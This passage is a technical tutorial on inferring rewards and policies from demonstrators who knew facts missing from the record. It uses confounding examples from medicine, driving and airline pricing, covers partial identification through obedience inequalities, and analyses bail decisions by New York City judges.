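# Inferring rewards and policies from demonstrators who know more than the learner

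## Learning goals from someone who saw more than the record shows

In imitation learning, an algorithm learns how to act from a record of someone performing a task. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses the same kind of record to infer what that person was trying to achieve. Both traditionally assume that the record contains all the information the person used to decide what to do.

Highway driving is a simple case where the assumption fails. Drone footage shows the position and speed of every car, but not its tail lights. Drivers brake when the tail light of the car in front comes on, so in the data the same gap at the same speed sometimes precedes braking and sometimes does not. In a toy version of this case from *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022), a learner reproduces the driver's choice frequencies exactly and still earns only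 half the driver's reward. More footage of the same kind would not help, since it would only make the estimate of those frequencies more precise.

The driver here is the demonstrator (many papers say "expert"), the person or system whose behavior is recorded. The learner is the algorithm that infers a reward or a policy from that record.

### States, rewards and noisy choices

A state s is the situation at one moment, an action a is what the demonstrator does in it, and a policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward r(s, a) scores a single action. The return adds up the rewards over time, usually with a discount factor β between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps in the future counts β^t as much as one now.

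Behavior cloning uses supervised learning to predict the recorded action from the recorded observation. The learner fits P(a | x), where x is the recorded part of the state, and then acts on the fitted probabilities. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead looks for a reward function under which the recorded behavior would be optimal or nearly so. The learner can then plan with that reward to get a policy.

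"Nearly" needs a model of how people deviate from the best action. The usual one is the softmax rule, also called the Boltzmann rule, which Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, writes as

π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ_b exp Q(s, b)

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β E[ log Σ_b exp Q(s′, b) ]

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and choosing by the same rule afterwards, s′ is the next state, and b runs over the available actions. The logarithm of the sum is a smooth approximation of the maximum. An action whose Q is one unit higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. Some versions divide Q by a "temperature", and a low temperature brings the choices closer to always picking the best action.

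Kang derives the rule from two models that predict exactly the same behavior. In one, the demonstrator maximizes return plus a bonus for acting randomly. In the other, which comes from economics, the value of each action includes a shock that only the demonstrator sees. So the standard model already allows for facts that only the demonstrator knows, but it assumes that the shocks are independent across actions and moments and don't affect what happens next. A tail light doesn't fit these assumptions, because it stays on for a while and predicts whether the car in front will slow down.

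### Seeing an action and setting one

In a causal diagram, each variable is a node, and an arrow runs from a cause to each variable it directly affects. A two-headed arrow marks an unrecorded cause that two variables share. The diagram helps distinguish P(y | a) from P(y | do(a)). P(y | a) is the distribution of the outcome y among cases where someone chose a. P(y | do(a)) is the distribution that would result if someone set a from outside in every case, which is called an intervention. On the diagram, do(a) deletes the arrows that point into a.

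*Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) uses a farmer's sprinkler to illustrate the difference between observing an action and choosing it. The season affects both how long the sprinkler runs and how much it rains. Days when the sprinkler ran for ten minutes therefore come disproportionately from certain seasons, so they are a poor guide to how slippery the pavement would get if the farmer set the timer to ten minutes all year.

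An unrecorded variable that affects both an action and its outcome (or the next state) is called an unobserved confounder, and it can make the worse action look better. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives the example of a clinic with two treatments, where patients' ages are rescaled to run evenly from 0 to 1. Physicians give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth and treatment 1 to everyone else. A patient recovers on treatment 0 if their age is below 0.4, and on treatment 1 if it is below 0.4 − Δ. With Δ = 0.1, treatment 0 is better for every patient whose recovery depends on the choice. But in the record, 37.5% of patients on treatment 1 recover and none on treatment 0 do, because physicians gave treatment 0 only to people too old to recover on either. If everyone got the same treatment, 40% would recover under do(0) and 30% under do(1).

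If privacy rules remove age from the record, the learner can no longer work out the 40%, as a second, hypothetical clinic shows. Physicians there assign treatments by lottery, giving treatment 1 to 80% of patients. Treatment 1 cures 37.5% of the patients who take it, and treatment 0 cures nobody. This clinic would produce the same table of treatments and recoveries as the first, but its recovery rate under do(0) is zero.

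A quantity is identifiable when unlimited data of the given kind, together with the stated assumptions, determine it uniquely. The recovery rate under do(0) is not identifiable. The table shows only that it lies between 0 and 80%, because the fifth who took treatment 0 did not recover and the other four fifths did not take it. Narrowing a quantity to a range or a set in this way is called partial identification. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) states that the effect of an action is in general not identifiable from the recorded variables without further causal assumptions or auxiliary information.

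### Who knew the missing fact

The physicians knew their patients' ages and the driver saw the tail light, but an unrecorded cause can also be hidden from the demonstrator, and this matters for the choice of remedy. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) distinguishes the two kinds of hidden confounder and illustrates them with airline fares. The staff who set the profit margins know about seasonal demand and upcoming events, which the dataset omits. These are privileged information, meaning facts that the demonstrator used to decide but the learner cannot see. Operating costs also affect the final fare, but the dataset omits them and the staff do not know them when they set the margin. These costs are confounding noise, meaning an unrecorded cause that is hidden from both demonstrator and learner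 and affects both recorded states and recorded actions. The thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) makes the same distinction and uses the same two terms.

Shao and colleagues write the recorded action as

a = π_E(s, u) + e

where π_E is the demonstrator's policy, u the privileged information and e the confounding noise, which averages zero. A learner that clones from the history of past states and actions ends up with the average of π_E given that history, plus the average of e given that history. The second term is not zero, because noise that persists over time has already left its mark on the earlier states and fares. The learner therefore copies the noise as if the staff had intended it.

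Past behavior therefore helps with one problem and worsens the other. High fares last week are evidence that it is high season, which is what the learner needs to know about u, but they also reflect last week's operating costs, which the learner should ignore.

Some missing facts do neither kind of damage. A footnote in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the case where neither the decision-maker nor the researcher observes part of the state. For example, a gene might change how well a drug works without the physician knowing about it or the chart recording it. If the chart holds everything the physician acted on, and nothing else links the gene to the prescription, then P(y | x, a) and P(y | x, do(a)) are equal. Outcomes vary more, but comparisons between drugs remain unbiased, and a faithful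 clone does as well as the physician. However, the gene becomes a confounder if it also causes a pallor that the physician notices and acts on but nobody records.

Real problems can contain several of these at once. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, simulate an ant-shaped robot in a maze. The demonstrator sees which way the robot's body faces. The learner gets only a compass, and an unrecorded wind disturbs both the compass reading and the robot's progress. A learner that uses every recorded variable may learn to turn right whenever the compass points east, which sends it into walls once the wind changes. In these tests, methods that ignored the confounding had success rates near zero.

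### Reward, policy and performance

How much the fact missing from the record matters depends on what the learner is for. A hospital reviewing its own practice wants to infer the reward, to learn which trade-offs its clinicians made. Someone simulating traffic wants the policy, to predict what a driver will do next. Someone building a self-driving car mostly wants a policy that performs as well as the demonstrator, even if it acts differently. The shortfall in performance is called the imitation gap, which is the demonstrator's expected return minus the learner's.

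Success at one of these goals does not guarantee success at the others. A learner can recover the driver's choice frequencies perfectly from the drone footage and still lose half the reward. It cannot recover the driver's actual policy, which depends on the tail light as well as the gap, because it never sees the light. In such cases, Shao and colleagues aim at most to recover the demonstrator's policy averaged over the possible values of the missing facts, weighted by their probability given the history.

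A learner can sometimes match the demonstrator's performance, though, without knowing the reward at all. Zhang and colleagues prove that copying the demonstrator achieves this if the learner sees everything that directly determined the action and no unrecorded cause links the action to anything else. They call performance imitable when the learner can use the record and the causal diagram to compute a policy guaranteed to match it. They show that performance can be imitable even when the return of each policy is not identifiable, and vice versa. A learner can even do better than the demonstrator. If a learner at the first clinic knew both intervention figures, it would give everyone treatment 0, and 40% would recover, compared with 30% under the physicians.

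Even with complete records, behavior alone doesn't determine the reward. Kang explains that adding Φ(s) − β E[Φ(s′)] to the reward, for any bounded function Φ of the state, leaves the softmax policy unchanged. The true reward is still among the candidates in that case, but it may not be when the records omit something the demonstrator knew. In an example from Benac and colleagues, doctors give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure, who are a quarter of the total, and treatment B to the rest, but the dataset omits blood pressure. Conventional IRL may then conclude that B is better and that the doctors err 25% of the time; under the softmax rule, B's estimated advantage is ln 3, or about 1.1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that giving B to a low-pressure patient does 10 units of harm and giving A to a high-pressure patient does 1. A doctor unable to measure blood pressure should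 then give everyone A, for an average harm of 0.75, compared with 2.5 if everyone gets B. The fitted reward favors B instead, and in a one-off decision no choice of Φ corrects this, because Φ shifts the reward of both treatments equally. The true reward depends on blood pressure, so a model built only from the recorded entries cannot represent it, however much data there is. The record also isn't enough to tell whether the 25% are mistakes or responses to missing facts. Benac and colleagues explicitly assume that the doctors are right.

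### The order of work

The practical work therefore starts, before any choice of algorithm, with a list of the facts that the demonstrator could have used but the record lacks, and then of the causes that neither the demonstrator nor the learner saw. The next step is to work out what the record and some defensible assumptions can identify, separately for the reward, the policy and the performance. The choice of method depends on the answer. A causal diagram may reveal a set of recorded variables that is safe to copy from. In other cases, the data may allow only bounds. An instrument, which is a recorded variable that shifts the input, is independent of the confounder, and affects the output only through the input, can sometimes separate the demonstrator's intentions from the noise. Designers who control the training may be able to change what the demonstrator sees or let the learner practice.

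The last step is a check that must be able to expose the original error. Predicting further actions from the same source is not enough, because new drone footage also lacks the tail light. Tagor and colleagues warn that in driving and robotics such failures become apparent only at deployment.

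## How standard methods infer the wrong reward

Suppose a demonstrator follows a policy π(a | s, u), which depends on the recorded state s and on privileged information u. The record holds s and a but not u, so even unlimited data reveal only how often each action occurs in each recorded state:

P(a | s) = Σ_u P(u | s) π(a | s, u)

The sum weights each possible value of the missing fact by how common it is in state s. Standard IRL then fits a single reward r(s, a) that would lead someone who saw only s to choose actions with these frequencies, even though the demonstrators also knew the missing fact.

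Softmax IRL is correct for one kind of missing fact, the private shocks described in the previous section. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) show that when the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-shaped curve with a longer right tail), averaging over them gives exactly the softmax rule. They call both assumptions restrictive and explain that economists make them largely to keep the computation manageable.

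### Doctors who know the blood pressure

The example from Benac and colleagues shows what happens with a different sort of missing fact. Doctors there give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and B to the rest, and the record omits the pressure. Assume that the patients look identical in every other respect, so that there is only one recorded state, and that each decision is a one-off, so that Q is simply r. The mixture formula gives

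P(A) = 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.25

and P(B) = 0.75. Under the softmax rule, the logarithm of the odds between two actions equals the difference between their values. The learner therefore infers

r(B) − r(A) = ln(0.75 / 0.25) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10

With the invented penalties from the previous section, giving B to a low-pressure patient has a penalty of 10, giving A to a high-pressure patient has a penalty of 1, and giving the right treatment has no penalty.

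| Policy | Average cost per patient |
|---|---|
| The doctors, who know the pressure | 0 |
| Always A | 0.75 |
| Behavior cloning: A for a random 25%, B for the rest | 2.06 |
| Always B, the best action under the inferred reward | 2.5 |

The clone gives each treatment in the right proportion, but often to the wrong patients. Of all patients, 18.75% need A but get B, with a penalty of 10 each, and another 18.75% need B but get A, with a penalty of 1 each. The clone also never learns to check the pressure, because the doctors already had the reading.

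Planning with the inferred reward does even worse than copying the doctors, and the more strongly the learner optimizes that reward, the worse it does. A learner that gives B with probability p has an average loss of 0.75 + 1.75p. Copying the doctors' frequencies means p = 0.75 and a loss of about 2.1. Halving the softmax temperature raises p to 0.9 and the loss to about 2.3. Always picking the action with the higher inferred reward raises the loss to 2.5.

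The inference fails because the frequencies measure how often B is the right choice, while B's average advantage over A also depends on how much better or worse it is for each patient. That advantage is +1 for three quarters of patients and −10 for the rest, which averages −1.75. The softmax rule cannot represent this skewed distribution. It models the variation in B's advantage as the difference between two independent Gumbel shocks, which is symmetric around zero, so under this model the treatment that is better for most patients must also be better on average.

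*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) has a closely related result for models trained on people's comparisons between options. When the comparisons depend on context that the model lacks, the learned utility aggregates over that context by Borda count, which is the average probability that people prefer an option to the alternatives. With only two options, this is a majority vote. B wins because three quarters of the patients "vote" for it, regardless of how much the minority loses.

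### Why more patients don't help

The doctors would have made the same choices however much the treatments differed, as long as A was better for low-pressure patients and B for high-pressure ones. Let c_L be how much worse B is than A for a low-pressure patient, and c_H how much worse A is than B for a high-pressure patient. Compared with giving each patient the better treatment, giving everyone A loses 0.75 c_H on average, and giving everyone B loses 0.25 c_L. A is therefore the better treatment to give everyone whenever c_L is more than three times c_H, but the doctors' record is the same whether or not this holds.

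A larger sample only makes the learner more confident. If exactly a quarter of the patients in a sample received A, the 95% confidence interval for B's inferred advantage runs from about 0.65 to 1.55 with 100 patients and from about 1.05 to 1.14 with 10,000. The interval narrows around 1.10 whether A or B would be the better treatment to give every patient at the hospital.

Real doctors make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, so their errors carry some information about the stakes, but not enough to infer the right reward. Suppose the doctors see each patient's pressure and choose by the softmax rule with a temperature of 1. They almost never err with low-pressure patients, where a mistake lowers the reward by 10, but they err with 27% of high-pressure patients, where it lowers the reward by 1. About 45% of all patients then receive A, and B's inferred advantage shrinks to 0.19 but still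 has the wrong sign. The overall frequency of A can't determine the stakes in both groups, because stakes of about 0.39 in each would also produce 45%, and B would then be the better blanket treatment.

This problem is separate from the ordinary ambiguity of IRL. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even the richest data identify a reward only up to the shaping terms described in the previous section. That ambiguity is fairly harmless for comparing policies in the same environment. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) shows that shaping shifts the value of every policy by the same amount, so the differences between policies are unchanged. It also proves that the logarithm of the recorded policy can itself serve as the reward. If r(s, a) = ln P(a | s), the exponentials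 of the rewards in each state sum to 1, so the logarithm of that sum is 0 and the future-value terms vanish from the softmax equations. The resulting policy chooses actions with exactly the recorded frequencies.

In the blood-pressure example, this reward is −1.39 for A and −0.29 for B. Every other reward that fits the record is also 1.10 higher for B, while the true reward is on average 1.75 higher for A. The theorem is sound, but it assumes that the doctors followed a softmax rule based on the recorded state, and they didn't.

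A good fit doesn't show that the record includes everything important. The same construction works for any table of frequencies without zeros, so a sufficiently flexible reward model can reproduce the frequencies perfectly whether or not something important is missing.

### Noise, indifference or different goals

A learner that doesn't observe blood pressure has to explain the doctors' varying choices some other way. Usually it attributes the variation to noise, assuming that the doctors prefer B but err a quarter of the time. Even then, the strength of the preference is unclear. Van der Laan and colleagues note that the data do not separately identify the scale of the reward and the temperature, so a mild preference that doctors follow carefully produces the same choice frequencies as a strong one that they follow carelessly.

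At a hospital where half the patients have low pressure, the same doctors would give each treatment half the time. The inferred difference would be ln 1 = 0, as if they didn't care which treatment a patient received, even though the wrong one can lower the reward by 10. At a third hospital, where 60% of patients have low pressure, the learner would infer that A is better by about 0.41. Doctors with the same training and aims would appear to have different values at each hospital, because the inferred reward depends on the mix of patients.

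This matters because a large part of IRL's appeal over cloning is that the reward can be reused elsewhere. A learner that used the reward it inferred at the original hospital in the third one would give everyone B, at an average cost of 6, compared with 0.4 for giving everyone A.

A similar problem arises in travel research. According to *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models of how people choose routes and activities, a model that omits relevant states can learn a reward that treats the effects of beliefs and constraints as preferences. For example, someone who appears to like staying at home may be looking after a child. City planners who mistook this for a preference would wrongly expect the person to stay home even after a nursery opened nearby.

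Another reading is that the record mixes demonstrators who want different things. Benac and colleagues describe IRL methods that explain variation this way, by fitting several reward functions or several hidden types of decision-maker. In the example, such a method could infer one group of doctors who favor A and another, three times as large, who favor B. A hospital might then send the smaller group for retraining.

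Separate records for each doctor would help here. If hospitals assign patients to doctors at random and every doctor responds to blood pressure, each should give A to about a quarter of patients. If the doctors disagree about the treatments, some should give mostly A and others mostly B. But hospitals rarely assign patients at random. Doctors on a ward that admits most of the low-pressure patients would seem to prefer A.

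### Symptoms of a missing fact

The most direct symptom is that demonstrators take different actions in the same recorded state. As Benac and colleagues point out, any policy based only on the record must treat two identical entries alike, so it cannot match both choices. In records with many continuous measurements, exact repeats are rare, so the analyst has to compare similar entries instead. This symptom is weak evidence, though, because the table of treatments would look the same if doctors gave A to a random quarter of their patients, or if one doctor in four always gave A.

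Errors that cluster in particular states are somewhat stronger evidence of hidden information, since uniform carelessness would spread them evenly. Benac and colleagues simulated an agent that moves across a plane and, on reaching a central region, turns left or right depending on a hidden variable. The learner saw only the agent's position. Conventional IRL predicted the agent's actions almost perfectly outside the central region but was right only 67.9% of the time inside it. In two harder versions with two branching points, accuracy there fell to just under 60%. However, errors can also cluster when nothing is hidden from the learner, because the softmax rule predicts the most variation where two actions are almost equally good.

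Apparent irrationality may also shrink when the analyst adds a variable. In the blood-pressure example, adding the pressure would cut the supposed error rate from 25% to zero. Benac and colleagues tested the effect of adding variables in a simulator of monthly chemotherapy decisions. Conventional IRL matched 87.9% of the simulated expert's decisions given only the time step, 91.7% given two tissue measurements as well, and 93.7% given every variable except the least predictive one. They also used real intensive-care records, in which clinicians treating low blood pressure chose among four options. Accuracy was 54.8% with time alone, 55.2% after adding variables that predict little, and 63.2% with everything in the record. The small gain from the weak variables suggests that relevance matters more than the number of variables. Nobody knows how much of the remaining 37% of unmatched decisions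 reflects bedside information, disagreement or error. Benac and colleagues also estimate how much missing information would be needed to make the clinicians' choices look optimal.

An added variable should improve predictions on decisions the model has not seen, because a flexible model fits its own training data better with almost any extra column. The variable must also date from before the decision, because an infusion rate recorded afterwards, for example, would "predict" the treatment perfectly.

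A variable can improve predictions of a demonstrator's choices without being a good reason for them. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding by the economists Eren and Mocan that judges gave longer juvenile sentences after unexpected losses by Louisiana State University's football team. Adding football scores to the court records would make the sentences more predictable, but a learner should not copy the judges' dependence on them.

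Bail decisions offer a more systematic test of whether unexplained choices reflect useful knowledge. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who could override an algorithm's advice on whether to release defendants before trial. It compared each judge's rate of pretrial misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests, with the rate the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Both groups overrode it at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so it would have been hard to tell the groups apart from their choices alone.

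Angelova and colleagues also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions from the recorded facts, which amounts to behavior cloning. Only the more skilled judges did better than this model. Most of the judges would have gotten better results without whatever they had added to the record. Benac and colleagues' assumption that the experts are right is therefore substantial, and it would have been wrong for most judges in this city.

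The law specifies what judges in the bail study should aim for, but in other settings the goals are uncertain too. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, observes that systematic mistakes by doctors, judges and managers are hard to detect because researchers don't know what these people want or what information they have. Demonstrators who know less than the researcher assumes can produce all the same symptoms.

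Data on outcomes can sometimes separate private knowledge from noise. Alur and colleagues studied 3,617 emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding, using nine recorded facts that feed into a standard risk score. They paired patients who were identical on all nine and checked whether swapping the physicians' decisions to admit or discharge them would change the number of errors. Among 500 pairs, 21 swaps would have added errors, 2 would have removed errors, and the rest would have made no difference. By chance, the first two counts would have been roughly equal, so the physicians evidently knew something that the nine facts did not capture. Yet their decisions were right only 55% of the time, while a simple cutoff on the risk score was right 79% of the time. A demonstrator can therefore have useful private information and still perform worse than a rule based on the record.

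The test treats the decision as a forecast, and Alur and colleagues caution that it does not account for decisions that change the outcome. In the hospitals they studied, a specialist, not the emergency physician, usually decided whether an admitted patient needed urgent treatment. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to college advisors, whose job is to change how students do. If the administrative data cannot explain a link between the advisors' actions and student outcomes, this suggests only that the advisors could be using other information.

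In the blood-pressure example, the test would get things backwards. Doctors who know the pressure always choose correctly, so every patient has a cost of zero whichever treatment they get, and the test finds no link between treatment and outcome. If the doctors instead gave A to a random quarter of patients, the average cost would be 0.75 among those who got A and 2.5 among those who got B, and the test would find a link. In this case, the average cost would reveal that the doctors were choosing at random. But two interchangeable treatments could also produce uniformly good outcomes. To tell skilled doctors from interchangeable treatments, someone would have to record the blood pressure or give some patients a treatment without regard to it.

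## Bounding the reward when the chooser's information is unknown

Two people can make the same choice because they want different things or because they expect different things. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, argues that a record of choices alone can't separate the two. One of his examples is the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers another player part of, say, $100, and both get nothing if the other player refuses. Proposers often offer half, which experimenters have taken as evidence of a preference for fairness. But a purely selfish proposer would also offer half if he believed that a $30 offer had a 30% chance of acceptance, a $40 offer a 40% chance, and so on. Offering x dollars would then bring in x(100 − x)/100 on average, which is highest at x = 50. Manski combines two kinds of preference with three kinds of expectation, and four of the six combinations lead to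 an even split.

Economists usually deal with this by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's probabilities match the true ones. Manski considers this "hopelessly optimistic" as a general rule, because a teenager estimating the payoff from college faces the same problems of inference as a labor economist. The assumption can also distort the inferred preferences. If students ignore their own ability when they estimate the payoff, a researcher who assumes they consider their ability may wrongly conclude that they don't care about the payoff.

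As a middle course, the analyst can assume that the chooser's probabilities were right given what the chooser knew, without assuming anything about what that was. This usually leaves a range of possible rewards.

### An inequality for each chosen action

Let w be the fact that determines how well an action turns out, such as whether a patient has a disease, and let u be everything the chooser knew about it. Someone who picks action a after learning u must expect it to do at least as well as any alternative a′:

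Σ_w P(w | u) [r(a, w) − r(a′, w)] ≥ 0

The analyst doesn't know u, but can average this inequality over all the occasions on which the chooser picked a. An average of numbers that are zero or more is itself zero or more, and the averaging removes u:

Σ_w P(a, w) [r(a, w) − r(a′, w)] ≥ 0

Here P(a, w) is the share of all cases in which the chooser chose a and the fact was w. The inequality means that the chooser could not have gained by switching to a′ every time they chose a. It holds whatever private signal the chooser had.

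This is called the obedience condition. When an adviser who knows more than the chooser tells the chooser only which action to take, the chooser is willing to obey if the inequality holds for every recommended action and every alternative. So any record that satisfies the inequalities can be explained by a chooser whose only signal was the adviser's recommendation. An analyst who wants to narrow the range of rewards further has to assume something about the signal.

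For example, suppose that doctors treat 50 of 100 patients. Later tests show that 30 of the treated patients were sick and 20 were healthy, while 5 of the untreated patients were sick and 45 were healthy. Treating a sick patient has a benefit b, treating a healthy one has a cost c, and leaving a patient untreated counts as zero. Withholding treatment from everyone who got it must not be an improvement, so

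30b − 20c ≥ 0, which gives c/b ≤ 1.5

Treating everyone who went without must not be an improvement either, so

5b − 45c ≤ 0, which gives c/b ≥ 1/9

The doctors could therefore regard the harm of overtreatment, c, as anything from one ninth to one and a half times the benefit of treatment, b. Treatment is worthwhile when the chance of disease is above c/(b + c), so this threshold lies between 10%, the rate of disease among untreated patients, and 60%, the rate among treated patients. Data on more patients would make both rates more precise but would not bring them closer together.

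The range is wide, but a learner can still use it. It should treat a new patient whose chance of disease is 70% and not treat one whose chance is 5%, because those choices are best under every reward in the range. If the learner knows only the overall rate of 35%, the best choice for a patient depends on which reward in the range is correct.

### Better-informed doctors reveal less

Now suppose that 35 of the 100 patients are always sick, but the doctors' information varies.

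| Doctors' information | Treated: sick, healthy | Untreated: sick, healthy | Possible c/b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14, 26 | 21, 39 | 0.54 exactly |
| Weak | 20, 30 | 15, 35 | 0.43 to 0.67 |
| As above | 30, 20 | 5, 45 | 0.11 to 1.5 |
| Strong | 34, 6 | 1, 59 | 0.02 to 5.7 |
| Perfect | 35, 0 | 0, 65 | Any positive value |

If doctors had no information to tell patients apart, they would treat some and not others only if they were exactly indifferent, so their choices would reveal the relative weight they give to overtreatment and undertreatment. Doctors with perfect information never have to make this tradeoff, so their choices don't show how they would make it. This makes it hard to infer rewards from the most capable demonstrators.

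The doctors in the blood-pressure example belong in the last row. Even if their records included blood pressure, the inequalities would show only which treatment suits which patients, not how much the choice matters. But the range would include the true reward, which the softmax estimate excluded.

Learning what the signal was, by contrast, narrows the range. Suppose we learn that the doctors of the original 100 patients had a test with four possible results, each of which occurred in 25 patients. They treated the two groups with the highest results, in which 22 and 8 patients were sick, and did not treat the other two, in which 4 and 1 were sick. Treating the second group was worthwhile only if 8b ≥ 17c, and leaving the third untreated was right only if 4b ≤ 21c, so c/b must lie between 0.19 and 0.47. A learner that ignored the doctors' information would have read the even split between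 treatment and no treatment as indifference and inferred a ratio of 0.54, which is outside this range.

All these ranges depend on the doctors' beliefs being accurate. If the doctors thought every patient's odds of disease were twice the true odds, the original limits of 1/9 and 1.5 would double to 2/9 and 3. If their error could be of any size, the record would be consistent with any positive ratio, which is Manski's original difficulty.

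### Choices that no reward explains

A flexible softmax model fits almost any record, but some records can't satisfy the obedience condition. Caplin and Martin (2011), in *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception*, use this condition to test whether people choose well given their unobservable perceptions. They call it "No Improving Switches" and check it by using a linear program to look for a utility function that satisfies all the inequalities.

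In one of the paper's examples, a person picks one of two positions on a screen. One position holds prize A and the other holds prize B, and A is in the first position 80% of the time. Suppose the person finds A 70% of the time, wherever it is. No preference between the prizes and no kind of blurred vision can make these choices optimal, although they may look like the choices of someone who wants A but has imperfect eyesight. The person chooses the second position 38% of the time, and it holds A on only 37% of those occasions. If they wanted A, they would do better to always choose the first position, which would get them A 80% of the time. If they wanted B, they should never choose the first position.

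Caplin and Martin justify the assumption of accurate beliefs by supposing that people have learned from long trial and error what tends to follow each choice. This is plausible for a repeated task with quick feedback, but less so for a doctor who never hears what happened to discharged patients. In the version published in 2015, they also use the condition to recover utility from choices.

How much people perceive can depend on how closely they look, and Caplin and the economist Mark Dean have extended the approach to people for whom attention takes effort. Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2025) instead study people whose perceptual capacity is fixed. If the limit is the same in every task, then someone could have perceived in one task whatever they perceived in another. The record must then show no way they could have done better by switching either actions or attention. Tasks with different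 stakes can therefore provide a test that isn't possible with a single task.

The inequalities can also bound the effects of changing what people know. Rambachan describes work by Bergemann, Brooks and Morris that bounds how such changes would affect welfare, both for one decision-maker and in games with several players. He also cites Gualdani and Sinha, who study individual choices under similarly weak assumptions about information. In the treatment example, a perfect test would raise the total benefit from 30b − 20c to 35b, a gain of 5b + 20c. Since c/b lies between 1/9 and 1.5, this gain is between about 7 and 35 times the benefit of treating one sick patient. A hospital could therefore decide to buy a cheap enough test without finding out what its doctors knew.

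### When the outcome is visible for only one action

So far, the record has included every patient's disease status. In practice, an analyst often learns the important fact only when the chooser takes a particular action, which is called the selective-labels problem. A judge's record shows whether a released defendant missed court, but not whether a detained defendant would have. Doctors find some heart attacks only in patients they decide to test.

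Suppose doctors learn whether a patient was sick only by treating them. The analyst still sees 30 sick and 20 healthy patients among the treated, so c/b is at most 1.5. But the 50 untreated patients could all have been healthy, so the lower limit falls to zero. The test also no longer rules anything out, because the analyst can always suppose that the doctors' private information was perfect for the patients they left untreated.

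A second doctor can help if the hospital assigns patients at random. Suppose this doctor treats 80 of 100 similar patients and finds 33 sick. The other 20 might all be healthy or all be sick, so between 33 and 53 of every 100 patients are sick. The first doctor found 30, which leaves between 3 and 23 sick among the 50 that the first doctor did not treat. The lower limit on c/b becomes 3/47, or about 0.06, compared with 0.11 when everyone's status is known. The calculation only requires that the two doctors see the same mix of patients. The second doctor can have different values or better information, and need not treat everyone the first would treat.

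Rambachan proves that bounds like these are necessary but not sufficient for detecting mistakes. The analyst must also assume that some recorded facts affect the chooser's predictions but not their preferences. Otherwise, a separate trade-off for each kind of case could justify almost any pattern of choices. He suggests basing this assumption on earlier research or on what the law allows decision-makers to consider, and checking how the results change under other assumptions.

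### Bail decisions in New York

Rambachan applied this method to bail hearings in New York City, where the rules required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court. He tested whether any combination of preferences and private information could justify a judge's decisions. The bail study by Angelova and colleagues compared judges with an algorithm, which doesn't answer that question because a judge can do worse than an algorithm simply by having different priorities.

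The test detects misrankings. Suppose that, among defendants of the same race and age, a judge releases some of the riskiest tenth, and 40% of those released miss court. The judge also detains some of the safest tenth, and at most 25% of those detained would have missed court. The releases make sense only if the judge tolerates a risk of at least 40%, and the detentions only if the judge tolerates no more than 25%. The judge's private information can't resolve the contradiction, because both rates describe defendants the judge selected after using that information.

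After exclusions, the data covered about 569,000 cases from arrests between November 2008 and November 2013. The cases were heard by 265 judges, who released 72% of the defendants. Rambachan tested the 25 busiest judges, who each heard at least 5,000 cases. New York courts assign judges to shifts by rotation, so judges who work the same kind of shift in the same court see similar defendants. Rambachan therefore used the cases of more lenient judges to bound how often the defendants detained by a given judge would have missed court, as in the example with two doctors.

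Half a million cases were too few to compare every combination of recorded facts. Reducing each fact to two values still left 134,062 combinations, with about four cases in each. Rambachan instead trained a model on defendants released by other judges and used it to sort defendants into ten levels of predicted risk. This coarser comparison can miss a judge's mistakes, but it doesn't make correct decisions look like mistakes.

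| Facts that may affect a judge's preferences | Judges with misrankings | After correcting for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 56% | 32% |

The main finding is that at least 20% of these 25 judges, or at least five people, make systematic mistakes. Their largest misrankings all involved defendants with very high or very low predicted risk. Where the data were informative, these judges behaved as if the difference in risk between the top and bottom tenths was smaller than it really was.

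The result depends on the restriction on preferences. In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) explain that an unrecorded family circumstance, perhaps caring for a young child, could produce false misrankings if it both raised the risk of missing court and made the judge more reluctant to detain. Random assignment may also be a weak point. A statistical check supported random assignment overall but rejected it for young Black defendants, and in the analysis by race and age, Black defendants accounted for three quarters of the largest misrankings. However, Rambachan found similar results when he replaced the bounds from random assignment with a direct limit on how much worse detained defendants could be than released ones. Rambachan and Ludwig also note that New York changed its bail rules substantially in 2019, so today's judges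 may behave differently.

A learner trained on these decisions should copy only some of them. Rambachan compared an algorithm with the judges who made mistakes, using worst-case estimates of social welfare because nobody knows how detained defendants would have behaved. Replacing these judges with the algorithm only for defendants with very high or very low predicted risk never lowered the estimate and raised it by up to 20%. Replacing them for all defendants lowered it by up to 25% under some assumptions about how bad unnecessary detention is. For defendants with mid-range predicted risk, the judges may well have known something useful that the records left out.

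### Modeling the chooser's beliefs

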